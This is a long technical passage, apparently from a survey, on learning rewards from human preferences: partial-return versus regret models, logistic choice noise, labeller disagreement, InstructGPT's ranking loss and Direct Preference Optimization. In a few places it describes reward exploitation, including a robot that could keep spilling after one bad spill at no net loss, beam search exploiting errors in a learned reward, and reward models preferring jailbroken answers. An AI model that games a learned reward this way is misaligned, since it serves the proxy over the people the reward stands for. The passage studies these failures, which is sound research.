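Kim's team reported that the method used real human preferences to solve control tasks on which earlier methods failed. It also outscored the standard partial-return learner on three of the four human-labelled datasets that Hejna and colleagues used. But the two methods differ in their networks and use of history as well as in the weights, so we can't tell how much the weights contributed.

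The weights can't be used in the second stage because an agent needs a reward at each step, and the weight of a step depends on steps that haven't happened yet. Kim's team therefore trained the policy on $\hat{r}_t$ alone. Discarding the weights is right if they describe a quirk of judging after the fact, but if they describe what the person cares about, the agent loses that information.

Only the product of weight and reward affects the predicted choices, which creates another ambiguity. A step with a reward of −6 and a weight of 0.5 contributes −3, as does a step with a reward of −12 and a weight of 0.25. The network could fit the answers equally well either way, but the agent would receive a penalty twice as large in the second case.

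Joseph Early and colleagues (2022) still summed the rewards but let each one depend on a memory of earlier steps. They trained recurrent networks, which carry a summary of earlier steps forward, on trajectories labelled with a total score instead of on comparisons. To train a policy, they included the network's memory in the agent's state. This lets the agent distinguish situations in which the same action earns different rewards, but it has to run the reward network's memory alongside its own and depends on what that memory records.

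Verma and Metcalf change the preference model less. Their extra loss term affects how the reward is divided among the steps, but they still model the person's choice as depending on an unweighted sum, so the second stage can use the rewards as they are. If people do give the worst moment extra weight, this method can represent that only by making the reward for that moment more extreme.

Some methods push the reward the other way. Nayak and colleagues penalize large rewards and large changes between neighbouring steps. For the late spill, rewards of 0, −1, −1 and −6 give a penalty of 18.2, while a reward of −2 at every step gives a penalty of 4, although both sum to −8 without discounting. The penalty has a weight of 0.001 in the loss, so it only weakly favours spreading the negative reward for a spill over the level steps before it.

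### Putting the past into the state

A defender of the sum can reply that these examples only show that the state leaves something out. The diner whose best main course depends on the starter has additive preferences once the state records which starter they ate. Reinforcement learning already uses rewards that depend on the past. Yu and colleagues describe exploration methods that count the agent's visits to each state and reward it more for reaching rarely visited ones.

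The reply works even for the peak and the end. Let the state include the previous step's reward $r_{t-1}$ and the worst reward so far, $m_t = \min(m_{t-1}, r_t)$, with both starting at zero. If no reward is positive, define a new reward

$$\tilde{r}_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(m_t - m_{t-1}) + (r_t - r_{t-1})\big]$$

When we add up the new rewards without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the average of the worst and last original rewards. For the late spill, the new rewards are 0, −1, 0, −5, which sum to −6. For the wobble, they are −3, 0, 0, 0, which sum to −3.

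The same trick works for any score. If the state contains the whole history, the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step changes the score, and these rewards add up to the score. So no set of consistent preferences could contradict the claim that people add up moments, unless someone also specifies what the state contains.

A richer state also requires more data. If a step's reward can take five values, there are 15 possible combinations of the worst reward so far and the latest one, so the corridor's 11 cells become as many as 165 states. Recording the whole history requires far more data, because ten moves from a single cell can form 1,024 different sequences, and a few hundred comparisons would rarely include the same one twice. A designer can keep the state small by deciding in advance what people remember, but that is another assumption about people and may be wrong.

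Memory also creates a mismatch between the clips and the task, because the person responds to the worst moment in a clip of a second or two, while the agent keeps track of the worst moment since the episode began. Suppose the robot spills a drink early in a long shift, so that $m_t$ falls to −6. A later mishap with a reward of −5 leaves $m_t$ unchanged. The agent loses 2.5 when the mishap happens and gets 2.5 back one step later if the tray is level again. After one bad spill, the robot can therefore keep spilling slightly smaller amounts with no net loss, as long as the shift ends well.

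Preference Transformer limits this problem by computing each reward from a window of recent steps no longer than a training segment. The agent then needs to remember those steps too, or it will receive different rewards in situations that look the same to it.

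## Whether choice noise is logistic

Regret, the bootstrapped return and the weighted average in Preference Transformer all replace the plain sum of rewards with another score. But they keep the logistic rule that turns a difference in scores into a choice probability, so any fault in that rule affects them too.

The rule rests on strong assumptions about how people choose. Since each segment has one score, a person's choices must fit a single ranking. If they usually prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C even more often. The error rate depends only on the difference in scores, so two pairs with the same difference produce the same share of mistakes, even if one pair is much harder to judge. The curve is also the same for every person and doesn't change as they get tired. Mistakes should almost disappear when the difference is large, but Christiano and colleagues didn't believe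 this, so they assumed that 10% of answers were random.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to the logistic rule. Every item has a fixed true score. Each labeller perceives that score plus a personal bias and always picks the item that seems better, so the randomness comes entirely from which labeller answers. The choices follow the logistic rule if the difference between two biases has a logistic distribution. It does when the biases are independent and come from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with the same spread for every item. Normally distributed biases lead to Thurstone's curve instead.

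Kaufmann and colleagues mention another justification, the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the distribution that assumes least beyond what is already known. This is a reason to use the logistic rule when we know little about people's mistakes, but it isn't evidence about those mistakes.

Even a perfect logistic fit would be weak evidence that choice noise is logistic. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that the logistic rule holds exactly if a designer draws winners from one source and, independently, losers from another. An item's score is then the logarithm of its probability under the first source divided by its probability under the second. A designer can produce such data without anyone comparing the items, by labeling a good program's outputs as winners and a bad program's outputs as losers.

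### Mistaken noise becomes mistaken reward

The algorithm infers the size of a reward difference from how often people choose the worse option. Suppose a delivery robot sometimes drops a parcel and sometimes scratches the floor, and a person's true reward is −3 for either. A dropped parcel is easy to see, so the temperature for comparing it with a clean run is 1, and the person prefers the clean run 95% of the time. A scratch is hard to see on video, so the temperature is 3, and the person prefers the clean run only 73% of the time.

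A learner that assumes a temperature of 1 for both pairs will infer a penalty of 3 for a drop but only 1 for a scratch. The agent will then scratch the floor twice to avoid dropping a parcel, because the learned penalty is 2 for two scratches and 3 for a drop. The true penalty for two scratches is 6. More answers would only make the learner more certain that the penalty for a scratch is 1. If the temperature were 3 for both pairs, both learned penalties would shrink to 1 and the agent would behave correctly, so the harm comes from noise that differs between pairs.

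When people split evenly between two clips, the Bradley-Terry model assigns a difference of zero, as *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) points out. The clips may be equally good, but people may also have been unable to tell them apart, or half may strongly prefer one clip and half the other.

### Faults in the noise and faults in the sum

Suppose the partial-return model predicts that people will choose a clip 95% of the time, but they choose it 73% of the time. We can't tell from this gap alone whether they are judging by something other than summed reward, or adding up the rewards correctly but choosing more randomly than the model assumes.

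Other results are easier to interpret because the shape of the noise doesn't matter. If we know that a person's reward is −1 per step, partial return predicts an even split between the two walks from cell 5 under any rule that gives equal scores equal chances, so a clear preference for the walk toward the goal would count against partial return. A stable cycle, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, would count against every score, including regret.

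*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* compares partial return, regret and the change in expected return as models that differ only in how they score a segment, and leaves aside irrationality and attitudes to risk. Knox and colleagues' 2022 finding that regret fits people's choices better than partial return likewise comes from comparing two scores under the same noise, so it doesn't test whether that noise is logistic.

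Regret does depend less on the exact curve, because the proof that it identifies the best policies doesn't require logistic noise.

The most direct test of the noise is to give people a known reward and check whether their choices follow the logistic curve. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) makes a related argument about people's actions, that if the standard model of noisy rationality can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, nobody can infer the correct reward from behaviour alone.

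### Choices that go in circles

People may compare options feature by feature without forming an overall score for each option. Suppose a person watches a robot make three drives and prefers the faster of any two, unless the slower one stays more than 15 cm farther from obstacles.

| Drive | Time | Closest approach to an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 seconds | 30 cm |
| B | 12 seconds | 40 cm |
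| C | 14 seconds | 50 cm |

The person prefers A to B and B to C, because an extra 10 cm is too little to matter. But they prefer C to A, because 20 cm is enough. No set of scores can reproduce these choices. If the person judges all three pairs equally often and with equal consistency, the logistic fit gives the drives the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair.

Psychologists call this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) reported that some participants made consistent and predictable circular choices among gambles he had constructed to elicit them. The experiment therefore shows that such cycles occur, but not that they are common.

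Researchers even disagree about whether intransitive preferences exist. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, explain that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because his analysis didn't allow each participant to have a different true ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsidered his data and argue that there is still no unambiguous evidence of intransitivity. One problem is that people change their minds. Someone who ranks the drives A, B, C on one day, B, C, A on the next and C, A, B on the third will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on two days out of three, even though their preferences are transitive each day. In three new tests, Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fitted any lexicographic semiorder.

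Stable cycles within one person are therefore probably rare, at least for gambles. But changing preferences are also a problem for the logistic rule. The learner is trained only on the combined answers, and it can't fit a cycle in them, whether the cycle comes from one person's odd rule, a change of mind or a disagreement between people.

### Noise that varies

In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that models of human feedback should be personal, contextual and dynamic. A user's conscientiousness probably affects how they evaluate an agent. A doctor may check an AI system's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. People also learn as they work, and their energy and motivation change.

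Lindner and El-Assady's position paper reports no experiment. It gives good reasons to expect the noise to vary but does not estimate how much. They note that even the mistakes simulated in B-Pref, such as giving recent events too much weight, are not based on human data. They also accept that researchers use simple models because these make learning tractable, and that more realistic models will probably make learning harder.

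Changes in choice noise over time could distort the learned reward, depending on when people see which clips. Christiano and colleagues collected answers while the policy was improving. If a labeller in such a procedure tires and answers more randomly, the most random answers will be about the best behaviour, and the learner will underestimate the differences between good clips.

### Labellers who disagree

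*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when the data leave out something that affects people's answers, such as who gave each answer. Its example is a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students.

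Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and that information about the grant is worth −1 to each of them and 20 to each of the others. The average is 3.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But if all users answer according to their own interests, 80% of the answers favor leaving it out, and the learned reward for mentioning it is 1.39 lower than for leaving it out. The result would be the same if the information were worth 200 to each of the others, because each person's answer counts equally, however much they care.

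With more than two options, the logistic fit can give the highest reward to an option that most people like less than another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited answers about randomly chosen pairs, the fit ranks options by their Borda count, a term from voting that here means an option's average probability of beating the others. Suppose 51 people out of 100 rank three clips A, B, C, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but A wins only 51% of its comparisons. B wins 49% against A and 100% against C, an average of 74.5%, so the learned reward is highest for B.

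B may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the designer may not realize that fitting the reward applies this voting rule, and labellers can manipulate the rule. If the 51 people who favor A pretended to prefer C to B, B would win only 49% of its comparisons and A would come first.

The fitted scores also depend on which pairs people compare. Pukdee and colleagues show that when no set of scores matches the true choice probabilities, the logistic fit finds the closest match in KL divergence, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. In the example, A would get the highest score if people compared A with B more than about 25 times as often as they compared either of them with C. Scoring the clips by regret would not help, because these people disagree about what is good.

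### Attitudes to risk

Cumulative prospect theory (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) describes people who weigh losses more heavily than equal gains and overweight rare events. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a learner that ignores these tendencies. In their simulation, a robot moves among pedestrians and chooses between seven actions. The researchers ran each action 50 times in every scene to estimate its possible outcomes, including rare collisions.

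A program then compared pairs of actions, taking all their outcomes into account. One version compared expected rewards. Two others followed prospect theory, one with stronger distortions than the other. In the stronger version, a loss counted three times as much as an equal gain, and a 1% chance of disaster was weighted as if it were about 12%.

The learner that assumed expected reward did best when the program also used expected reward. When the program followed prospect theory, a learner that estimated the distortions along with the reward did substantially better, and more data did not close the gap. Tung and colleagues call these results preliminary. The experiments used five runs per condition and no human subjects. They show that a mismatch can worsen the learner's performance, but not that people follow prospect theory when they judge robots.

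These results concern the score. They are not evidence against logistic noise, because every program and learner in the experiment used it. A learner that assumes expected reward can fit an exaggerated fear of collisions only by making the collision penalty too large. The regret model has the same weakness, because its state values are averages over chance outcomes. The problem is less direct with ordinary clips, because each shows a single outcome, but someone who watches a near miss may still judge it by the collision they imagine.

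### When the order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model often doesn't need the right curve. They assume only that labellers are right at least half the time and that their accuracy rises with the difference in true scores, which holds for both the logistic and normal curves. A correct ranking is then enough for a system that just picks the best of several candidates. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly show that a model fitted to pooled answers ranks options by their average value if people's deviations from that average are independent and have the same distribution for every option. They prove that without such a condition, no algorithm can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone.

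Sun and colleagues' formal guarantee is narrower than their argument, because it applies only if the learned order agrees with more than 85% of the labels. In one of their examples, labellers are correct about 67.5% of the time, so even a perfect ranking would agree with only about that share of the labels.

They also ran more than 12,000 experiments with language-model responses, using another reward model to simulate the labellers. They compared the logistic fit with a classifier that predicts from a single response whether it won its comparison, and used each method to pick the best of 500 responses. The classifier generally did better, although the logistic fit won when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The simulated labellers followed the logistic rule, so the logistic fit often lost even though its assumption was true. Having the right noise model evidently matters less than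 one might expect for picking a single best response. The experiments did not include labellers with a different kind of noise.

When an agent adds up rewards over many steps, the best policy can depend on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order, as in the earlier choice between quitting and finishing a two-step job. Assuming the wrong noise curve can distort those sizes. Suppose people's noise is normal and they compare each of two clips with the same baseline. If the clips are better than the baseline by 1 and 3 standard deviations of the noise, people choose them 84% and 99.9% of the time. A learner that assumes logistic noise would infer differences of about 1.7 and 6.6, which puts the second clip about four times as far above the baseline as the first, instead of three.

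### Estimating the noise

The noise can also be learned from the data. Fitting a separate temperature for every pair would not work, because any choice rate above one half would then be compatible with any positive difference in scores. Fitting one for each person works only if people share a reward, because one person's answers determine only the ratio of reward to temperature.

Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate the noise for each option instead. One version of their method, distributional preference learning, gives option $a$ a mean $\mu_a$ and a spread $\sigma_a$, and predicts

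$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. This is Thurstone's 1927 law with unequal spreads and no correlation. It could represent the scratched floor as an option with a wide spread. To tell a wide spread from a small penalty, the learner would need to see similar scratches compared with clips of many different qualities.

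The researchers tested the method on a public dataset of chatbot responses. For half of the pairs, people had chosen the more helpful response, and for the other half, the less harmful one. The method estimates the share of variation in value that comes from differences between responses. This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 when the researchers pooled the two sets without marking which standard each label followed. A low share can therefore be a sign that labellers used different standards.

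The researchers also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the pooled data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. A second version of their method, which estimates a probability for each of several possible values, reduced this to 13.4% when they scored each response by a pessimistic estimate, the bottom 1% of its distribution. Without the pessimistic scoring, the rate was 32.1%, worse than the standard model's, so estimating the noise helped only when they used it to make the score more cautious.

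*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also describes a probabilistic reward model, of which the Bradley-Terry model is a special case.

### Preferences without a single score

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, treat the replacement of pairwise preferences by individual rewards as an approximation that learning can do without. They start from a general preference function $p^*(y \succ y')$, which gives a probability for each pair directly. It can represent the three drives in a circle, with each preferred to the next 90% of the time. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

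$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $y$ is a response from the policy and $y'$ is a rival response from a fixed source. The function $\Psi$ never decreases, and the last term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy.

If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, the inverse of the logistic function, and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the objective is the same as in standard RLHF. Raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% then adds 2.3 to the objective, slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90%. If $\Psi$ is the identity function, the same two improvements add 0.009 and 0.4. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that this second version, called Identity Preference Optimization, could avoid overfitting in a small synthetic test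 where a log-odds method was prone to it.

This version still gives each response a single number, its average chance of beating a rival from the fixed source. If the source picks rivals uniformly, ranking options by this number gives the same order as the Borda count. If we ignore the reference policy, the group of 100 people would still get B, and the three drives would still tie.

Nash Learning from Human Feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Without a reference policy, it would choose A for the group and would choose each of the three drives a third of the time. According to the survey, an online version of Identity Preference Optimization is equivalent to an algorithm from the Nash Learning paper.

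These methods compare complete responses and don't produce a reward for each step. A preference function fitted to two-second clips could predict every choice a person makes, including circular ones, but an agent couldn't use it to plan an hour-long task without a further rule for combining the clips.

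## The model in language-model fine-tuning

People who label data for language models usually compare complete responses. A labeller reads a prompt $x$ and two responses to it, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and picks the better one. If we treat a whole response as one action, the segment has a single step and its partial return has a single term, $r(x, y)$. The partial-return model becomes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \text{logistic}\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

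which is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward of a response as its score.

Language-model fine-tuning avoids several problems that arise with robot clips. The return has only one term, so the preference model doesn't need to assume that people add up moments, and the reward can depend on the whole text, including its worst sentence. Both responses follow the same prompt, so neither starts from a better position. Every episode lasts exactly one response, so adding a constant to all rewards gives the agent no reason to prolong or shorten it. But the preference model still assumes logistic noise and leaves out whatever would happen after the response.

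The scores also mean little when compared across prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proves that adding to the scores any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy under the usual training objective. If a poem written for one prompt scores 5 and a recipe written for another scores 3, we can't conclude that the poem is the better response.

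### From the best of four to rankings

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied reward learning to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Their labellers picked the best of four responses, because reading the prompt takes time and a choice among four makes better use of it. The team extended the choice rule in the way Luce's axiom suggests:

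$$P(y_b \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x, y_i)}}$$

With rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the first response has a 0.61 probability of being preferred. The formula reduces to the logistic rule when there are only two responses.

In one task, the model continued a passage from a book with 24 more tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After the model was trained on 5,000 choices, people preferred its text to the original model's 88% of the time when the aim was positive sentiment and 86% when it was vivid description. Summarizing was harder, and models trained on 60,000 choices learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labellers were told to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. They liked the results better than summaries written by people, but no better than the first three sentences of the article.

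The labels were noisy. On sentiment and one of the two summarization tasks, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired labellers on 38% of sentiment questions and 46% of summarization questions.

OpenAI's InstructGPT followed in 2022. As *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the team split every ranking into pairs. $K$ responses make $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four make 6 and nine make 36. The loss for a prompt is the average over its pairs, where $y_w$ is the response that ranked higher and $y_l$ the one that ranked lower:

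$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y_w, y_l)} \log \text{logistic}\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response appeared in $K - 1$ pairs. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together prevented the overfitting and saved computation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that without the averaging, prompts with more responses would dominate the loss. A prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four.

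When pairs are taken from a ranking, some information about the noise is lost. If three responses were equally good and a person judged each pair separately under the logistic rule, the answers would form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, a quarter of the time. Pairs from a single ranking never form a cycle, so they can't show whether a labeller's separate choices would have been consistent.

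*A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a later extension that handles ties by averaging the log-probabilities of the two possible choices. The 2017 loss already handled ties this way.

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and labellers made independent mistakes, this rate of agreement would require each labeller to pick the better response with probability 0.84, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.6.

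### One reward at the end of the text

InstructGPT's reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, took a prompt and a complete response and returned one number. The team shifted these numbers so that responses written by the labellers averaged zero, then trained the language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each episode consisted of one prompt, one response and one reward. Researchers call this a contextual bandit, because the agent makes one decision and the episode ends. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) describes InstructGPT's rankings in the same terms, with the current prompt as the only state.

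A language model nevertheless writes one token at a time, so PPO needs a reward for each token. The reward model contributes nothing until the last one. Every token also carries a penalty for departing from the model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that training started from:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x, y) & \text{at the last token} \\ 0 & \text{before it} \end{cases}$$

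Here $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, not the randomness of people's choices. The penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. For Ziegler's team, it also defined part of the task, because labellers judged style while the penalty kept the text coherent. The team used a discount factor of 1 across tokens, so the final reward counted in full for the first token.

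InstructGPT's training worked well by the labellers' standards. They preferred responses from the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the model it was fine-tuned from, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples.

### Training without a reward model of people

In mathematics and programming, training often no longer needs a model of human choice. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, credit much of the recent progress in these fields to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rewards the model based on whether its answer is correct. They argue that this method covers only a limited share of realistic tasks. Reliable checks are hard or impossible to write for safety-critical decisions, customer service and much of education, so training for these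 tasks still depends on preferences.

The logistic loss can still be used when a checker replaces the human labeller. For their own mathematics data, Kim and colleagues generated eight solutions to each problem, kept the problems that had both correct and incorrect solutions, and marked the correct ones as preferred. This gave about 69,000 pairs, none of which involved a human choice. The logistic rule then serves only to separate good text from bad, so it doesn't matter how accurately it describes people's choices.

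Where preferences remain, developers can also drop the separate reward model while keeping the preference model, which is what Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov and colleagues start from the same objective as InstructGPT, which is to maximize the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This problem has an exact solution:

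$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The more reward a response earns, the more the best policy raises its probability, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. $Z(x)$ is infeasible to compute because it sums over every possible response. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{113}$ possible continuations of 24 tokens.

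But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses. Putting the difference into the logistic rule and replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy $\pi$ in training gives the DPO loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \text{logistic}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

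Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards of 2 and 1, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The implied rewards are $\log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38$ and $\log(0.27/0.5) = -0.62$. Both are 1.62 lower than the true rewards, but the difference between them is still 1, so the preference model predicts the same choices.

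Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as existing methods, including those based on PPO, on sentiment, summarization and dialogue tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO is simpler but makes the same assumption about how people choose, so if labellers don't follow the logistic rule, it inherits the error.

### The sum returns, with tokens as steps

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the implied reward, apart from the constant for the prompt, is

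$$\hat{r}(x, y) = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

This sum is a partial return in which each token is a step. The loss therefore has the same gradient with respect to the log-probability of every token in a response, as it did with respect to the reward of every step in a robot clip.

The implied reward is a sum over tokens, so a longer response amplifies the average token's contribution, whether positive or negative. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, one response has 300 tokens and the other has 100, and training has raised the log-probability of each token by 0.05 on average, an increase of about 5% in its probability. The implied rewards are 1.5 and 0.5, and the model predicts that a labeller will choose the longer response with probability 0.73. If the average change is −0.05 instead, the probability is 0.27.

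The probabilities at each position must add up to 1, so training can't add a bonus to every token. It can still favor length by making the token that ends the text less likely.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show in *From r to Q* that the expected implied reward on text the reference model generates is $-\beta$ times a KL divergence, so it must fall below zero once the policy has changed. Developers often prepare the reference model by training it on the chosen responses. DPO then tends to make even those responses less likely, which had puzzled practitioners. The loss can still improve if the log-probabilities of the rejected responses fall further. With $\beta = 0.1$, if the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses fall by 10 and 30, the implied rewards are −1 and −3, and the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is 0.88.

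The expected implied reward is positive on text that the trained policy generates, because the KL divergence now enters with the opposite sign. Each additional token adds zero or more on average, so longer responses tend to have a higher total implied reward.

The 2024 paper describes an experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarize Reddit posts. The researchers generated summaries using beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step instead of one. Five beams raised the share of comparisons the model won by 10 to 15%. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and won less often, even though GPT-4, which judged them, tends to favor long answers. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

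### Token rewards as advantages

DPO's implied reward for a token need not be the true reward for that token. In Rafailov and colleagues' derivation, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action adds one token. The best policy under the KL penalty then satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The right-hand side is the true token reward plus shaping with $\Phi = V^*$, which makes it the optimal advantage in this setting. When we add it up over a response, the values of all the intermediate states cancel:

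$$\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) = V^*(s_0) + \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The value after the last token is zero. The value of the prompt, $V^*(s_0)$, is the same for both responses, so it cancels from the comparison as $Z(x)$ did. *2D-DPO* (2024) gives the same derivation step by step.

DPO fits advantages even if people choose by the sum of token rewards. This causes no conflict, because partial return and regret predict the same preferences between complete responses to the same prompt if nothing follows the response. We can't tell from such preferences which model labellers follow, and for training it makes no difference.

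Under the advantage reading, DPO might learn which tokens were responsible for a judgement. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the offer from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. The trained model's implied rewards changed mainly at the altered words. This is encouraging, but Rafailov and colleagues present it as a qualitative observation and call for a larger study.

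### A reply and the rest of the conversation

A chatbot's reply seldom ends the conversation. In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues argue that the usual training of chatbots makes sense only if labellers take this into account. Their argument has six steps:

1. A conversation is a sequential task, since each reply affects what the user writes next.
2. Labellers compare single replies, so every segment has one step.
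3. If they choose by partial return, the learned score is the reward for that reply alone.
4. Training favors the reply with the highest score, which is right only if later turns don't count, or in other words if the discount factor is zero.
5. The comparisons can't support a discount factor of zero, because one-step segments reveal nothing about discounting.
6. If labellers choose by regret instead, the learned score approximates the optimal advantage, and the reply with the highest advantage is the best one whatever the discount factor.

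The code is the same in both cases. Only the interpretation of the learned score differs, which changes the justification for training on one reply at a time.

Knox and colleagues warn against confusing turns with tokens. PPO treats the tokens of a reply as a sequence, with no discounting in Ziegler's experiments, but the user does nothing between tokens. Writing token by token is a way to search an enormous set of possible replies. The long-term consequences begin after the last token, when the user answers.

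Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a program has crashed. The chatbot can guess at the cause, which is worth 1 to the user and ends the conversation. Or it can ask for the error message, which is worth nothing now but lets it give an answer worth 3 in the next turn.

| Reply | Reward now | Reward later | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Ask | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Labellers who judge only the reply in front of them choose the guess with probability 0.73, and the trained chatbot will guess. If they judge by regret instead, they choose the question with probability 0.88, and the same training produces a chatbot that asks.

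Labellers who judge by bootstrapped return will make the same choices as those who judge by regret if their forecasts are accurate, because both replies follow the same conversation. If the forecasts assume an ordinary chatbot in later turns instead of the best possible one, training improves on that chatbot but may not reach the best policy. The argument therefore only requires labellers to look ahead and be roughly right about what they expect.

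### Evidence from labellers

In the talk *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, Knox (2023) hypothesises that labellers choose by regret, and suggests that this explains why fine-tuning works so well. The success of chatbots is weak evidence for this, because many tasks end after one reply, and a labeller who ignores the future does no harm in those tasks. Only 8.4% of the prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data were chat, while 45.6% asked the model to generate a text.

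A direct test would use pairs like the guess and the question, where the reply that is better now leads to a worse conversation. Researchers could continue each conversation many times with real users, measure how well it ended, and check whether labellers who had seen only the first reply chose the one with the better outcome. They would also need separate ratings of how useful each reply was on its own, because a preference for a reply that is more useful and also leads to a better conversation would fit both models.

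Knox and colleagues' evidence for the regret model comes from people judging a delivery task on a grid rather than dialogue. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people imagine how events will unfold and compare decisions with the alternatives. This research makes it plausible that contractors look ahead when ranking replies, but it doesn't show that they do, or that they do so accurately.

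One decision by the InstructGPT team is weak evidence to the contrary. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labellers at first rated whether each response was potentially harmful. The team dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text, and asked instead about visible features such as violent content. Judging the next turn of a conversation is easier than judging all later uses of a text, but it requires the same kind of forecast.

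### Regret in the training objective

Kim and colleagues build looking ahead into the loss itself. Their method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), keeps the logistic rule but changes the score. They define the regret of a step as

$$V^{\pi^*}(s_t) - Q^{\mu}(s_t, a_t)$$

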